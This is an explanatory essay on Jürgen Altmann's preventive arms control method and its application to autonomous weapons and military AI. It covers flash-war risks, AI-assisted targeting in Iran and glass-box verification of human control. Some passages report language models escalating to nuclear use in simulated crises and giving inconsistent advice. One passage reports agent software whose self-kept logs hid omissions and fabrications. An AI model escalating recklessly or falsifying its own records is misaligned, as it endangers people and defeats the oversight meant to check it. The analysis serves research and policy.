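# Jürgen Altmann's preventive arms control and its application to military AI

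## What is preventive arms control, and how does an assessment work?

Preventive arms control means agreeing on limits to a military technology, or to its use, before armed forces introduce it. The limits are based on military technology assessment, the study of what a new technology could do in war and what harm would follow, in order to avoid that harm. Most arms-control treaties have instead capped or cut arsenals that states had already built.

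Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher at TU Dortmund University in Germany, helped develop the method and has applied it to nanotechnology, armed robots and military AI. He has worked on technical problems of disarmament since 1985, partly by building sensor systems that inspectors could use to check compliance with treaties. In 2009 he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who press for limits on military robots. He is retired but still lectures in Dortmund.

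### Why weapons need their own assessment

Technology assessment is an established field whose practitioners advise parliaments and the public on the side effects of new technologies. In *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, Altmann (2026) observes that they have rarely studied weapons. Textbooks omit the subject, and only a handful of the 188 reports that the German parliament's technology assessment office had published by late 2025 deal with it. He finds this gap odd because weapons are designed to injure and kill, whereas civilian engineering treats injury and death as failures.

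Armed forces assess new weapons to find out how to make their own side stronger, and since 1945 think tanks such as the RAND Corporation in the United States have helped them. Altmann instead asks whether a weapon would make war more likely or more terrible, and how states could prevent that. He grounds the question in the UN Charter, the German constitution and international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). The two kinds of analysis overlap, because their technical findings can be the same and planners who rely on nuclear deterrence also have reason to fear a destabilising weapon.

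The larger difference from civilian technology is that an assessment's results are harder to act on. When a civilian technology turns out to be dangerous, a state can pass a law, require licences, send inspectors and prosecute offenders, and most citizens accept this for the sake of safety. No authority above states can regulate them in the same way, so limits on weapons exist only where states accept them voluntarily, and the states that most need to agree are often potential enemies.

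States without a protector arm themselves, which creates what the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma in 1950. A state that buys missiles purely for defence also increases the threat to its neighbours. They buy missiles too, perhaps better ones, and all of them end up less safe than before. Arms control, the mutual limitation of armaments and forces, is one way out. Altmann gives it three goals: to avoid war, above all nuclear war; to limit the damage if war comes anyway; and to save money. A measure that serves one goal can work against another, so he puts avoiding war first. Agreement is still hard, because every limit conflicts with the wish to win a war should one break out, and checking compliance requires openness that armed forces dislike.

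### From Cold War missiles to a list of criteria

The idea of preventive arms control grew out of bad experience with Cold War weapons. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2005) names three that made the military situation more dangerous: the hydrogen bomb, the long-range ballistic missile and the missile with several warheads. Once these were in service, governments found it very difficult to agree on reductions. The clearest example is the missile with several warheads. The American physicist Herbert York argued in 1970 that multiple warheads and missile defences each spurred the development of the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited missile defences and capped the number of missile launchers, but they did not limit the number of warheads and went on to compete over that instead.

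In 1993 a committee of the German parliament asked the parliament's technology assessment office whether politicians could judge military technologies earlier, while they were still in research and development. Petermann, Socher and Wennrich (1996), in *Kontrollkriterien für die Bewertung und Entscheidung bezüglich neuer Technologien im Rüstungsbereich*, answered with six dimensions of assessment:

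- danger to arms-control treaties and to confidence between states
- a new qualitative arms race
- threats to stability
- humanitarian law
- proliferation, the spread of weapons and weapon technology
- dual use, the property of serving both civilian and military purposes

Altmann was one of two outside experts whom they singled out for thanks for detailed comments on the text.

German physicists were meanwhile building a small research community around such questions. Altmann recounts in *Germany*, his overview of the country's disarmament research in physics, that the Volkswagen Foundation supported three university groups from 1988 and that their cooperation grew into a research association, FONAS, in 1996. After the 1998 election, the federal government resumed its funding of peace research, and five of the new projects collaborated on preventive arms control. The money lasted little more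 than a year, and the groups published their first results in the journal *Wissenschaft und Frieden* in 2001.

The ten criteria Altmann uses come from that journal and that year, and he credits them to his colleagues Götz Neuneck and Christian Mölling. Their list goes beyond the six dimensions of 1996 by including weapons of mass destruction and a whole group of criteria for harm to people, nature and society. Dual use is no longer a separate criterion, but researchers face it as a design problem at the end of the assessment, when they must decide how far a military limit must extend into civilian life.

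Altmann extended this work by applying the list of criteria to a whole field of technology. Petermann and colleagues had examined two areas in depth, information technology for military command and non-lethal weapons. Altmann's 2005 report listed more than twenty possible military applications of nanotechnology, the engineering of structures up to 100 billionths of a metre in size, and estimated when most of them would arrive. He then assessed them against the criteria and derived limits in seven areas. *Military Nanotechnology* (Altmann, 2006) expanded this to book length, with a discussion of how to design limits and a digression on self-replicating machines, which remain hypothetical.

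By then the Cold War was over, and Altmann had to answer the objection that the gravest threats came from terrorists and failed states, which would not be partners to a treaty. He replied that such groups were unlikely to develop sophisticated weapons themselves and would instead acquire those that advanced states had developed and then exported or let spread. Limits among those states would therefore protect against terrorists as well. This argument is strongest for weapons that require large laboratories and test ranges. Altmann (2017) concedes in *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control* that many newer technologies are cheap and widespread, and that small, inconspicuous facilities could make some products with downloaded software.

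### The four steps

An assessment has four steps, which researchers from several disciplines carry out in contact with practitioners. Small satellites, one of the applications in the 2005 report, are a convenient example.

Scientists and engineers begin by working out what the technology could physically do, including a weapon's properties, how its effect would travel, and what it would do to the target. Altmann, for example, expected nanotechnology to make satellites and their launchers small and cheap within roughly five to twenty years.

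In the second step, researchers ask which military missions and targets are probable, which unusual uses are possible and what collateral damage could follow. Swarms of small satellites, for example, could watch the ground and relay messages. They could also ram another satellite, or dock with it and tamper with it. Small rockets could launch them at short notice from almost anywhere, including ships and aircraft. Warning time would range from minutes for targets in low orbits to a few hours for those in the highest.

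In the third step, the researchers assess these findings against the ten criteria. Satellites give early warning of attack and carry commands to nuclear forces, so the ability to destroy them suddenly would be dangerous in a crisis. It would also hinder the general ban on space weapons that many states have sought for decades.

The fourth step is to design limits and verification, the methods by which parties check that the others comply. Altmann counts a limit as preventive if it takes hold before acquisition, so the designers have to choose whether it should apply to research, development or testing. They also consider legitimate uses. In the satellite case, he proposed a ban on space weapons with exceptions for small satellites that serve other purposes. Ideally, governments then negotiate a treaty based on the proposal.

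The first two steps are forecasts, which are difficult to time. Petermann and colleagues point out that too little is known early on about what the technology will be able to do, but by the time more is known, so much money may have been spent that the project is hard to redirect. Military systems also tend to combine technologies in ways that nobody planned at the start. The modern cruise missile became possible only when miniature electronics, a new navigation method and better engines were combined, and research on the neutron bomb began as a search for a missile-defence warhead. Petermann and colleagues advise assessing a technology once enough is clear about it to form an informed opinion, and monitoring the field until then. The right time has to be judged separately for each technology.

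### The ten criteria

The criteria fall into three groups. Those in the first protect arms control, disarmament and international law:

1. Existing or intended treaties. Would the technology break an arms-control treaty, or open a way round one? Firearms without metal, for instance, would escape the detectors that inspectors rely on.
2. Humanitarian law. Could soldiers use it and still spare civilians, the wounded and those who surrender, without causing superfluous injury?
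3. Weapons of mass destruction. Could it serve in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons? Much faster computers might allow new nuclear warhead designs without test explosions.

The second group concerns stability:

4. Destabilisation. Would it make a surprise attack more promising, or shorten the time for warning and decision?
5. Arms race. Would its introduction by one state push others to follow?
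6. Proliferation. Would it spread to further states or groups (horizontal proliferation), or lead its owners to acquire more or newer types (vertical)?

Humans, the environment and society make up the third:

7. Dangers to humans. Could it hurt people outside war, through accidents, health risks or use by criminals?
8. Dangers to the environment and sustainable development. Could new explosives or materials, for example, damage plants and animals?
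9. Dangers to societal and political systems. Could tiny battlefield sensors end up as tools for spying on citizens?
10. Dangers to societal infrastructure. Could it disrupt the supply and information networks on which civilian life depends?

Altmann uses "stability" in two senses. General military stability exists when neither side can expect to succeed by starting a war. Crisis stability concerns the short term. If one side fears that a surprise attack could cripple its forces, it comes under pressure to attack first, and the situation is highly unstable when both sides have that fear. In 1996 Petermann and colleagues thought that the stability criterion had largely lost its old function in Europe, though they kept it for regions with open rivalries. Altmann, whose caution has held up better, kept the criterion without that reservation because the United States, Russia and China still maintained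 and trained forces for a war with one another, even if such a war then seemed remote.

In Altmann's view, the arms-race criterion also covers pressure among allies. A country that fell too far behind its leading partner could no longer fight alongside it, so it modernises to keep up. He remarks that nobody in these debates suggests the leading partner, the United States, should slow down instead.

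### What one negative finding triggers

In the 2026 article, Altmann says a negative assessment in a single dimension is enough to require a study of possible limits. His 2005 wording was looser. He wanted the criteria to reveal where a technology brought "special dangers", which could allow an assessment to pass over ordinary ones.

Under the stricter rule, a good result on one criterion cannot cancel a bad result on another. For example, Altmann says nanotechnology would make targeting more accurate, which would allow smaller warheads and spare bystanders. This counts in favor of precision weapons under humanitarian law. But the same accuracy would make surprise attacks more promising, which counts against them under the stability criterion. That bad result is enough to move the weapons on to the fourth step.

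The ten criteria do not include military advantage, so the third step does not record whether a weapon could bring a quick victory or save the lives of the soldiers who use it. Researchers consider benefits later, when they design the limits. In the 2006 book, Altmann bases his recommendations on a balance of benefits, risks and costs, which also takes into account whether verification is feasible. This formula does not set how much weight a military advantage should have against a danger.

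The nanotechnology study shows how much depends on this balancing. Altmann found motives for an arms race in nearly every application and reason to fear proliferation in all of them. Under the 2026 rule, either finding would have been enough to make the whole field a candidate for limits, but he recommended them in only seven areas. He could not have chosen those seven from the criteria alone, so he must have also judged how grave each danger was and what drawbacks a limit would have. The rule also lets every criterion trigger a study equally, although Altmann (2020), in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, calls the prevention of war the highest priority. That priority, too, can affect the assessment only in the fourth step.

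The scores are also inexact. Altmann admitted in 2005 that a "certain arbitrariness" in marking an application negative, neutral or positive is unavoidable because of special cases and exceptions, and that the line between direct and indirect effects is fuzzy. Since one negative mark is enough to require further study, a single disputable score can matter a good deal. The best defence of this low threshold is that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. A false alarm leads only to more research, because the rule requires a study and not a ban. A missed danger may put a weapon into service, and the Cold War showed how hard it is to remove one. A defence ministry could still fairly object that a test which nearly every new weapon fails gives little help in deciding which to limit first.

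Petermann and colleagues meant their dimensions to order the argument and to make participants say openly how much weight they gave to each, not to settle that question. They wrote that arms-control concerns would compete with security, research, economic and industrial policy, and that politicians would have to weigh them all. Altmann likewise expects bargaining inside each government, between those who put military strength first and those who see national security as part of international security. He thinks political arguments will count as much as scientific ones, and he hopes that assessment can give the scientific ones more weight.

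## What does the assessment find about armed robots and military AI?

Altmann's 2005 report found that armed robots posed dangers under all three groups of criteria. Most writers now call such machines autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Hardly any existed at the time, so he judged them by the speed, size and intelligence he expected better computers to make possible.

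### Armed robots under the criteria

In the group on treaties and law, Altmann expected armed robots to undermine the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which had capped tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons since 1990. The treaty's definitions do not mention crews, so a robotic copy of an ordinary tank would count towards the limits. But a new kind of machine might not, such as a robotic tank that weighed less than 16.5 tonnes and carried a small electromagnetic gun. This finding now matters much less in practice, because Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and ended it in 2015. Altmann listed no problem with armed robots under weapons of mass destruction, although he noted elsewhere in the report that crewless bombers or submarines could carry nuclear weapons.

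Altmann's main legal objection was based on humanitarian law. He thought that telling fighters from civilians, and recognising who was wounded or wanted to surrender, required roughly human intelligence, which machines would not reach for "at least one decade". Until then, in his view, using a machine that chose its own targets would break the law.

The gravest findings concerned stability. Armed robots would act and react very quickly. If two opponents of similar technical ability stationed them close together, both would feel strong pressure to attack fast, and either could mistake a movement, an accident or a fault in its warning system for an attack. Altmann thought very small robots were even more dangerous. A state could secretly send them into an opponent's territory before a war, ready to strike important command equipment, and an opponent who found one could hardly tell whether it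 was there to spy or to attack. Altmann also saw the same motives for an arms race and the same risk of proliferation in armed robots as in the rest of the field.

The assessment found less serious dangers for people, nature and society. Altmann expected police forces to keep a human in charge of any weapon for constitutional reasons, but he thought this protection might not apply in occupied countries. Robots patrolling borders, the sea or the air in peacetime could cause accidents, and a crash could damage infrastructure. He listed no specific harm to the environment.

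The main objections to armed robots and military AI concern humanitarian law and stability, and technical progress affects them in opposite ways. A machine that recognised a surrendering soldier as reliably as a human does would largely answer the legal objection. But it could still start a war by reacting too fast, and that danger grows as machines get faster, even if they identify every target correctly.

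### The legal objection in 2026

The decade Altmann had given ended in 2015. By 2020 he no longer gave a date and said only that it was doubtful an algorithm could comply with humanitarian law. He also described two general weaknesses of military AI. Minor changes to an image can make recognition fail, and developers have few real battles to train their systems on. A computer can play millions of rounds of a game with fixed rules, but developers of systems for war must rely on simulated battles, which may not resemble real ones.

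The United States has since used AI to help select targets in its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that American forces used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence data, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude, which runs inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Military staff use Maven to plan strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it does part of the work that Altmann thought machines could not do lawfully.

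On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The strike is weak evidence against AI. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who worked from outdated information. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, writes that investigators found the military had missed an analyst's note about changes at the site and that its computer systems did not exchange data. It is uncertain whether Claude played a part in the attack, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, so software that compared old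 and new images might have prevented the strike.

According to Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, asking whether AI made the mistake is too narrow, because software, databases and people work together in one targeting system. On this view, speed matters even when a human approves every strike. Semafor describes how Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports from a hearing in Washington that critics fear people can no longer check targets as fast as AI proposes them.

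The early record does not support the claim that AI targeting will spare civilians through greater precision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the first American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the rise, but supporters of AI targeting still have to demonstrate the humanitarian benefit they claim.

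Supporters also hope that armed robots will show more restraint than soldiers. As Altmann and Sauer (2017) summarise the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, a machine has no fear or instinct for self-preservation, so it could delay returning fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. The delay would help civilians only if the machine used it to identify its target correctly. Maven's record contains little about the hardest part of that task, recognising in the middle of a fight that someone has been wounded or wants to surrender. The legal objection is therefore still open, but it now depends on how well particular weapons perform in tests, and Altmann's 2005 forecast can no longer settle it.

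### Why autonomy could start an arms race

In 2017, Altmann and Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, worked out the stability objection in an article that also recommends a ban. They begin with why armed forces would want autonomy. A remotely controlled drone has to send data to an operator and wait for a command, which takes time, and an enemy can jam or hijack the radio link. An autonomous drone reacts sooner, which gives it an advantage over a remotely controlled opponent.

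Once one state deploys such weapons, others have a strong reason to follow. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if it faced a competitor with fewer scruples.

Others could follow fairly easily, because autonomy is largely a matter of software, which anyone can copy and hackers can steal. Much of the hardware comes from civilian industry. The laser sensors used in self-driving cars, for example, had fallen from five-figure prices to a few hundred dollars by 2017. Autonomous weapons give export controls few things to stop, unlike nuclear weapons, which need ores, centrifuges and a large state programme. Altmann and Sauer thought that any country developing remotely controlled armed drones could also produce autonomous ones of some military value. The number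 of countries with armed drones had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Terrorist groups could make do with crude versions, since they would not need to meet a professional army's standards of reliability or law.

The weapons would spread because they are easy to copy, but an arms race also requires each side to think it dangerous to fall behind. Altmann added this second point in 2020. He expected autonomous weapons to cause a much faster race than remotely controlled drones had, because armed forces want them for combat against capable opponents.

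Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that commanders have a motive to keep humans involved in decisions, because autonomous weapons that malfunctioned could destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene. Work's remark suggests, however, that armed forces may abandon this caution if they believe a rival has done so.

### How a false alarm could become a war

The crisis argument depends on how much time a defender has. In 2020 Altmann calculated typical times of about six hours for a long-range bomber to fly 5,000 kilometres, about 33 minutes for an intercontinental missile to cover 10,000 kilometres, and 7 to 20 seconds for a supersonic missile to arrive from 10 kilometres away. With remote control, communication alone would take a few of those seconds, leaving the operator even less time to think.

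Suppose two states in a severe crisis have swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Each state must program its swarm to dodge or shoot back within a split second of any sign of attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive to fire. Then a sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket. One swarm fires, the other detects a real attack and fires back, and fighting begins before any human has looked at the evidence. Altmann calls this a "flash war". The two sides could not rehearse the encounter, and their engineers could not predict every possible outcome.

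Altmann and Sauer support this scenario with cases from civilian life and from the Cold War:

- In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million, because the pricing programs of two sellers kept reacting to each other. One of the sellers eventually stepped in.
- On 6 May 2010 automated high-speed trading played an essential part in a "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange. Automatic circuit breakers suspended the trading and stopped the fall.
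- American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. The causes included sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape that someone had loaded by accident. People checked and found the errors, and they had at least 10 to 30 minutes to do so, or hours in the case of bombers.

These cases are analogies, and none involved testing a weapon. The two market cases show that programs written separately can drive each other to a result that neither owner wanted. The false alarms show that sensors make mistakes and that having time to check helps. It is still unknown how often two swarms would misread each other or how well engineers could build in safeguards. In one respect the danger is greater with swarms than in markets, because an exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no authority above states could halt two swarms.

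Because machines have no instinct for self-preservation, a state could program its swarm to absorb a first strike and wait for a human decision. Altmann and Sauer expect many swarms to be cheap and disposable, which makes this option more realistic than their scenario suggests. An owner who can replace the drones has less reason to use them before they are destroyed. Waiting would risk much greater losses if the swarm were protecting a warship or an airfield.

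Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to conflicts in which both sides have comparable systems. An opponent without autonomous weapons cannot respond at machine speed, so the loop of reaction and counter-reaction cannot start.

### The temptation to strike first

Autonomous weapons could also make a planned attack more attractive. The attacker risks no crews, which makes going to war politically easier, especially in democracies. Small drones are cheap, and a swarm can attack from many directions at once and overwhelm the defence. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro drones. Such drones could carry a few hundred grams at most, but that might be enough to kill a political leader or damage an antenna or a sensor.

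Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these advantages is radically new by itself and base their case on the combination. They also cite 2016 war games by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, as confirming that decision-makers with drones use force in situations where they would have hesitated to send crewed aircraft. That result is about the drones of the time and supports only the point about crews.

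The gravest possibility is an attack on nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms able to reach missile launchers, command systems or submarines would make nuclear-armed states more nervous, even if no attacker trusted the swarms to destroy everything. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer agree that AI could help an attacker find and hit mobile missiles and submarines. But they expect large, varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, because an attacker would still need large forces to destroy protected and widely scattered targets. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. This danger is greatest between unequal opponents, unlike the danger of a flash war, which requires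 equal ones.

In its war with Russia, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. In 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to put more weight on air attacks, explicitly including those by drones, as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons. Russia has not responded to the strikes with nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that such attacks lead quickly to nuclear war. But this is only a partial test, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear first strike would follow.

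### AI in command and early warning

In 2005, Altmann was already concerned about AI in battle management, the direction of forces in combat, as well as in weapons. He thought that better AI would lead commanders to rely more on automatic decisions, so that opponents in a crisis might slide into war faster. He also expected humans to keep the situation tightly under control before any fighting began. He does not repeat that expectation in his 2026 article, where he writes that military AI can greatly reduce the time for warning and reaction and so increase the risk of escalation. He cites the SIPRI study for this, so the article and the study are not independent assessments.

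Chernavskikh and Palayer focus on decision-support systems, which sort data, predict events or recommend actions. People tend to accept a machine's output without much scrutiny (automation bias), and they find it harder to object when the system is opaque or time is short. AI may predict well where a missile will land, because physical laws govern its flight, but it may fail at judging an opponent's intentions, which can matter most in a nuclear crisis. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, for example, chose not to report an alarm that turned out to be false.

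A decision-support system can affect the use of nuclear weapons without controlling them. American early-warning satellites, for instance, detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. If an enemy disabled them in a conventional war, the United States might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer see the greatest danger in states that keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, as Russia and the United States do. China and India typically store warheads separately from launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake.

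Altmann accepted in 2020 that AI could also reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, because it might process more information and so help people make better decisions. Faster analysis shortens a crisis only if leaders also act sooner, and they could instead use the extra minutes to check the warning.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with language models allow a limited test of these concerns. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Both sides chose their moves at the same time. Occasionally a random accident replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

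Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 percent of the games. They used nuclear weapons less often, although each model used tactical ones in most of its games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by making already extreme moves more severe. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

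OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines set the turn on which a game would end but did not shorten the model's time to think, so this difference is not clear support for the argument about speed. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the story in those scenarios.

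AI models are more likely to advise leaders than to replace them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the most restrained model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent of its answers, and the least restrained did so in 23 percent. Most of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers.

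These rates do not show whether AI advice would be worse than human advice. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 study as evidence that language models often escalate more than people do. Jensen and colleagues attribute that comparison to a different experiment, in which Lamparth and colleagues simulated a conflict between the United States and China without nuclear options.

Their clearest warning is that a model may answer the same question inconsistently. They asked each model every question five times, with the possible answers in a different order each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. A commander who asked only once would not know that the same system might give different advice if asked again.

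## What limits did Altmann propose, and could compliance be checked?

In 2005 Altmann wanted states to ban nearly all armed uncrewed vehicles and aircraft. He has since narrowed this to a ban on autonomous weapons. States can accept the narrower ban more easily because they could keep their remotely controlled drones. But compliance is much harder to check, because inspectors can see whether a drone carries weapons but not whether it could use them on its own.

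### From crewless weapons to autonomous ones

The 2005 proposal would have banned all reusable, armed, mobile systems without a crew, starting at the development stage. Altmann included remotely controlled machines because a state could deploy them in large numbers and later secretly switch them to autonomous operation. The ban would have required few changes at the time because most armed forces had no such weapons, though the United States would have had to stop mounting Hellfire missiles on its Predator drones. He left out cruise missiles because many armed forces already owned them, and he did not want a treaty on new weapons to also require states to scrap old ones.

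If states refused, Altmann wanted them at least to leave aiming and firing to a human, to count uncrewed tanks and aircraft under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, and to build no new kinds of nuclear-weapon carriers. He doubted that the rule on human control would last where many uncrewed weapons monitored and threatened each other, so he also asked for strict limits on their numbers.

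Altmann proposed much stricter limits for small machines. He wanted to ban almost all mobile systems below a size limit somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 metres, whether military or civilian, armed or unarmed, including insects fitted with electronics. The exceptions were for exploring other planets and dangerous buildings, inspecting narrow pipes and performing surgery. Inspectors would carry microscopes and could visit companies, police forces and biology laboratories.

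In 2013 Altmann still thought a general ban on armed uninhabited vehicles (his term for vehicles and aircraft without a crew) would be best. But he did not expect the United States, Britain or Israel to give up their armed drones soon, so he worked out the fallback in more detail. Its core was a new rule in humanitarian law requiring a human decision for every single weapon release. For remotely controlled vehicles he added:

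- a ban on space weapons and on new kinds of crewless nuclear-weapon carriers, such as a bomber without a pilot
- the size limit from 2005, again with civilian machines included
- caps on the numbers of larger armed aircraft and ground vehicles, with separate classes for light ones

Armin Krishnan, a researcher at the University of Texas at El Paso, argued in 2009 that states would not agree to ban autonomous weapons and could not verify a ban. He preferred restrictions, such as letting the weapons attack only inside a mapped box that reconnaissance had shown to contain only military targets, and not allowing their software to learn. Altmann answered that checking the box first would remove much of the weapons' military advantage. He also thought that proving the software could not learn would require deeper access to it than any armed force would grant.

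By 2017 Altmann and Sauer were asking for a ban on deploying and using autonomous weapons, in wording that no longer covered development. They also considered weaker options, but thought a voluntary code of conduct would do nothing for stability. The leading powers could agree to keep their swarms apart, or away from nuclear weapons, but Altmann and Sauer thought none of them would accept losing that much military capability. That objection applies at least as strongly to the full ban they preferred, although a full ban would also address the legal and ethical concerns.

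In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) gave up the broad ban as a practical aim. He still considered it the best solution for security and verification, but thought it was too late because about 40 countries had armed drones. He thought a ban on autonomous weapons was still possible, perhaps for a few more years. It could require an accountable human to control every attack, with exceptions for close-in defences such as the American Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship.

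### ICRAC's positions and Altmann's own

Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for talks about banning autonomous armed systems, nuclear-armed crewless systems and robotic space weapons. It proposed only to limit the range and armament of remotely controlled weapons and where states could deploy them, whereas Altmann proposed to ban these weapons.

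A workshop in Berlin in September 2010 was intended as a first systematic study of how to design and promote arms control for armed robots, according to Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control for Robots*. Most participants adopted a statement, while others disagreed with its wording, ethics or political strategy. The statement called for a ban on autonomous weapons and for limits on the number, range, payload and endurance of remotely controlled ones. Its limits on small machines were milder than Altmann's, since they would cover only machines carrying weapons. Altmann helped draft the statement and signed it, although he still favoured a total ban. Krishnan also signed it, a year after rejecting a ban on autonomous weapons as unrealistic.

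ICRAC then presented its case at the United Nations, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Altmann delivered the opening statement for ICRAC (2014) at the first meeting of experts in Geneva. Others have since spoken for the group, including Asaro, who presented a statement on ethics at a UN meeting in May 2025.

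ICRAC's concerns now extend beyond weapons that fire by themselves to AI that proposes targets to people. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025), ICRAC warns that the speed of such systems can make human judgement meaningless, and it calls for armed forces not to use AI in targeting insofar as the practice is shown to break international law. Altmann's proposals of 2017 and 2024 would leave such systems legal as long as a human kept meaningful control of each attack.

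### Why the narrower ban is harder to check

Inspectors could check a ban on armed crewless vehicles largely by eye. They would look for bomb bays, machine guns and weapon mounts under aircraft wings, and watch military exercises to see whether anyone practised firing. States did much of this under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

None of these checks works for a ban on autonomy, because the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself. Altmann and Sauer note that the difference may be a single checkbox on a screen. No state would let foreigners read its weapons' software, and even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspection. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence has called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

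Altmann's reply, which he first gave in 2005, is that most of the law of war has the same problem. Nobody can inspect a rifle to make sure its owner will spare civilians, so investigators judge the act afterwards. Several bans on particular weapons, such as expanding bullets, have no verification, and states usually respect them anyway.

This comparison works better for some dangers than for others. Shooting prisoners rarely wins a war, but secretly preparing autonomous swarms might give an army a decisive advantage. Altmann and Mark Gubrud, a physicist then at Princeton University, accept that states might secretly prepare an autonomous mode for weapons they declared to be under human control. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they expect inspections and national intelligence to expose any programme large enough to be a strategic threat. They assume that effective autonomous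 weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. However, developers can do some of this testing in simulation and much of the rest on drones that remain legal.

### How the glass boxes would work

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, an ICRAC working paper, sketch a way to check attacks afterwards. Altmann updated it in 2024. It works as follows:

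1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The codes could be stored on physical keys without which the weapon would not work.
2. A program computes a hash of the recording, which is a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters even one bit. The state keeps the recording. A tamper-proof device at the control station stores the hash and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design would be open to everyone.
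3. A glass box on the weapon registers the shot and its time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data. It also receives the control station's code over the radio link, which shows that the two were connected.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes. Nobody can reconstruct the recordings from them.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the recordings of some attacks, which it picks at random or because they look suspicious. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones. It also checks that the command came before the shot.

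An attack would look suspicious if a weapon had reacted faster than a human could, or if a swarm had split into more groups than a realistic number of operators could steer.

A recorded click does not prove that a human made the decision. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which Sharkey wrote, rejects control in which a program selects a target and a person merely approves it. He cites an experiment with an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles, where operators with this kind of control became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. The glass-box scheme preserves the operator's view and the timing, so investigators could at least see what the operator had looked at and for how long.

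Gubrud and Altmann require much more than human approval of a strike. The commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Taken literally, this would rule out many uses of targeting software such as Maven, even when a human approves each strike. States that use such software would therefore probably not support the treaty.

### Forged, missing and destroyed records

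The hash can reveal later changes to a recording, but not whether the recording was false from the start. A state could feed staged video and a fake command into the control station, and the hash would still match. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They rely on the large amount of consistent evidence that a forger would have to produce.

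Missing recordings are a more basic problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which concerns software agents and not weapons, proves that signatures and hashes on the entries a party submits cannot establish that it obeyed a rule, because the remaining entries still pass every check if the party leaves out a violation. The paper also cites an experiment on the software that runs an AI agent, in which experimenters inserted 28 omissions and fabrications. A chain of hashes exposed none of them when the software kept its own log, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

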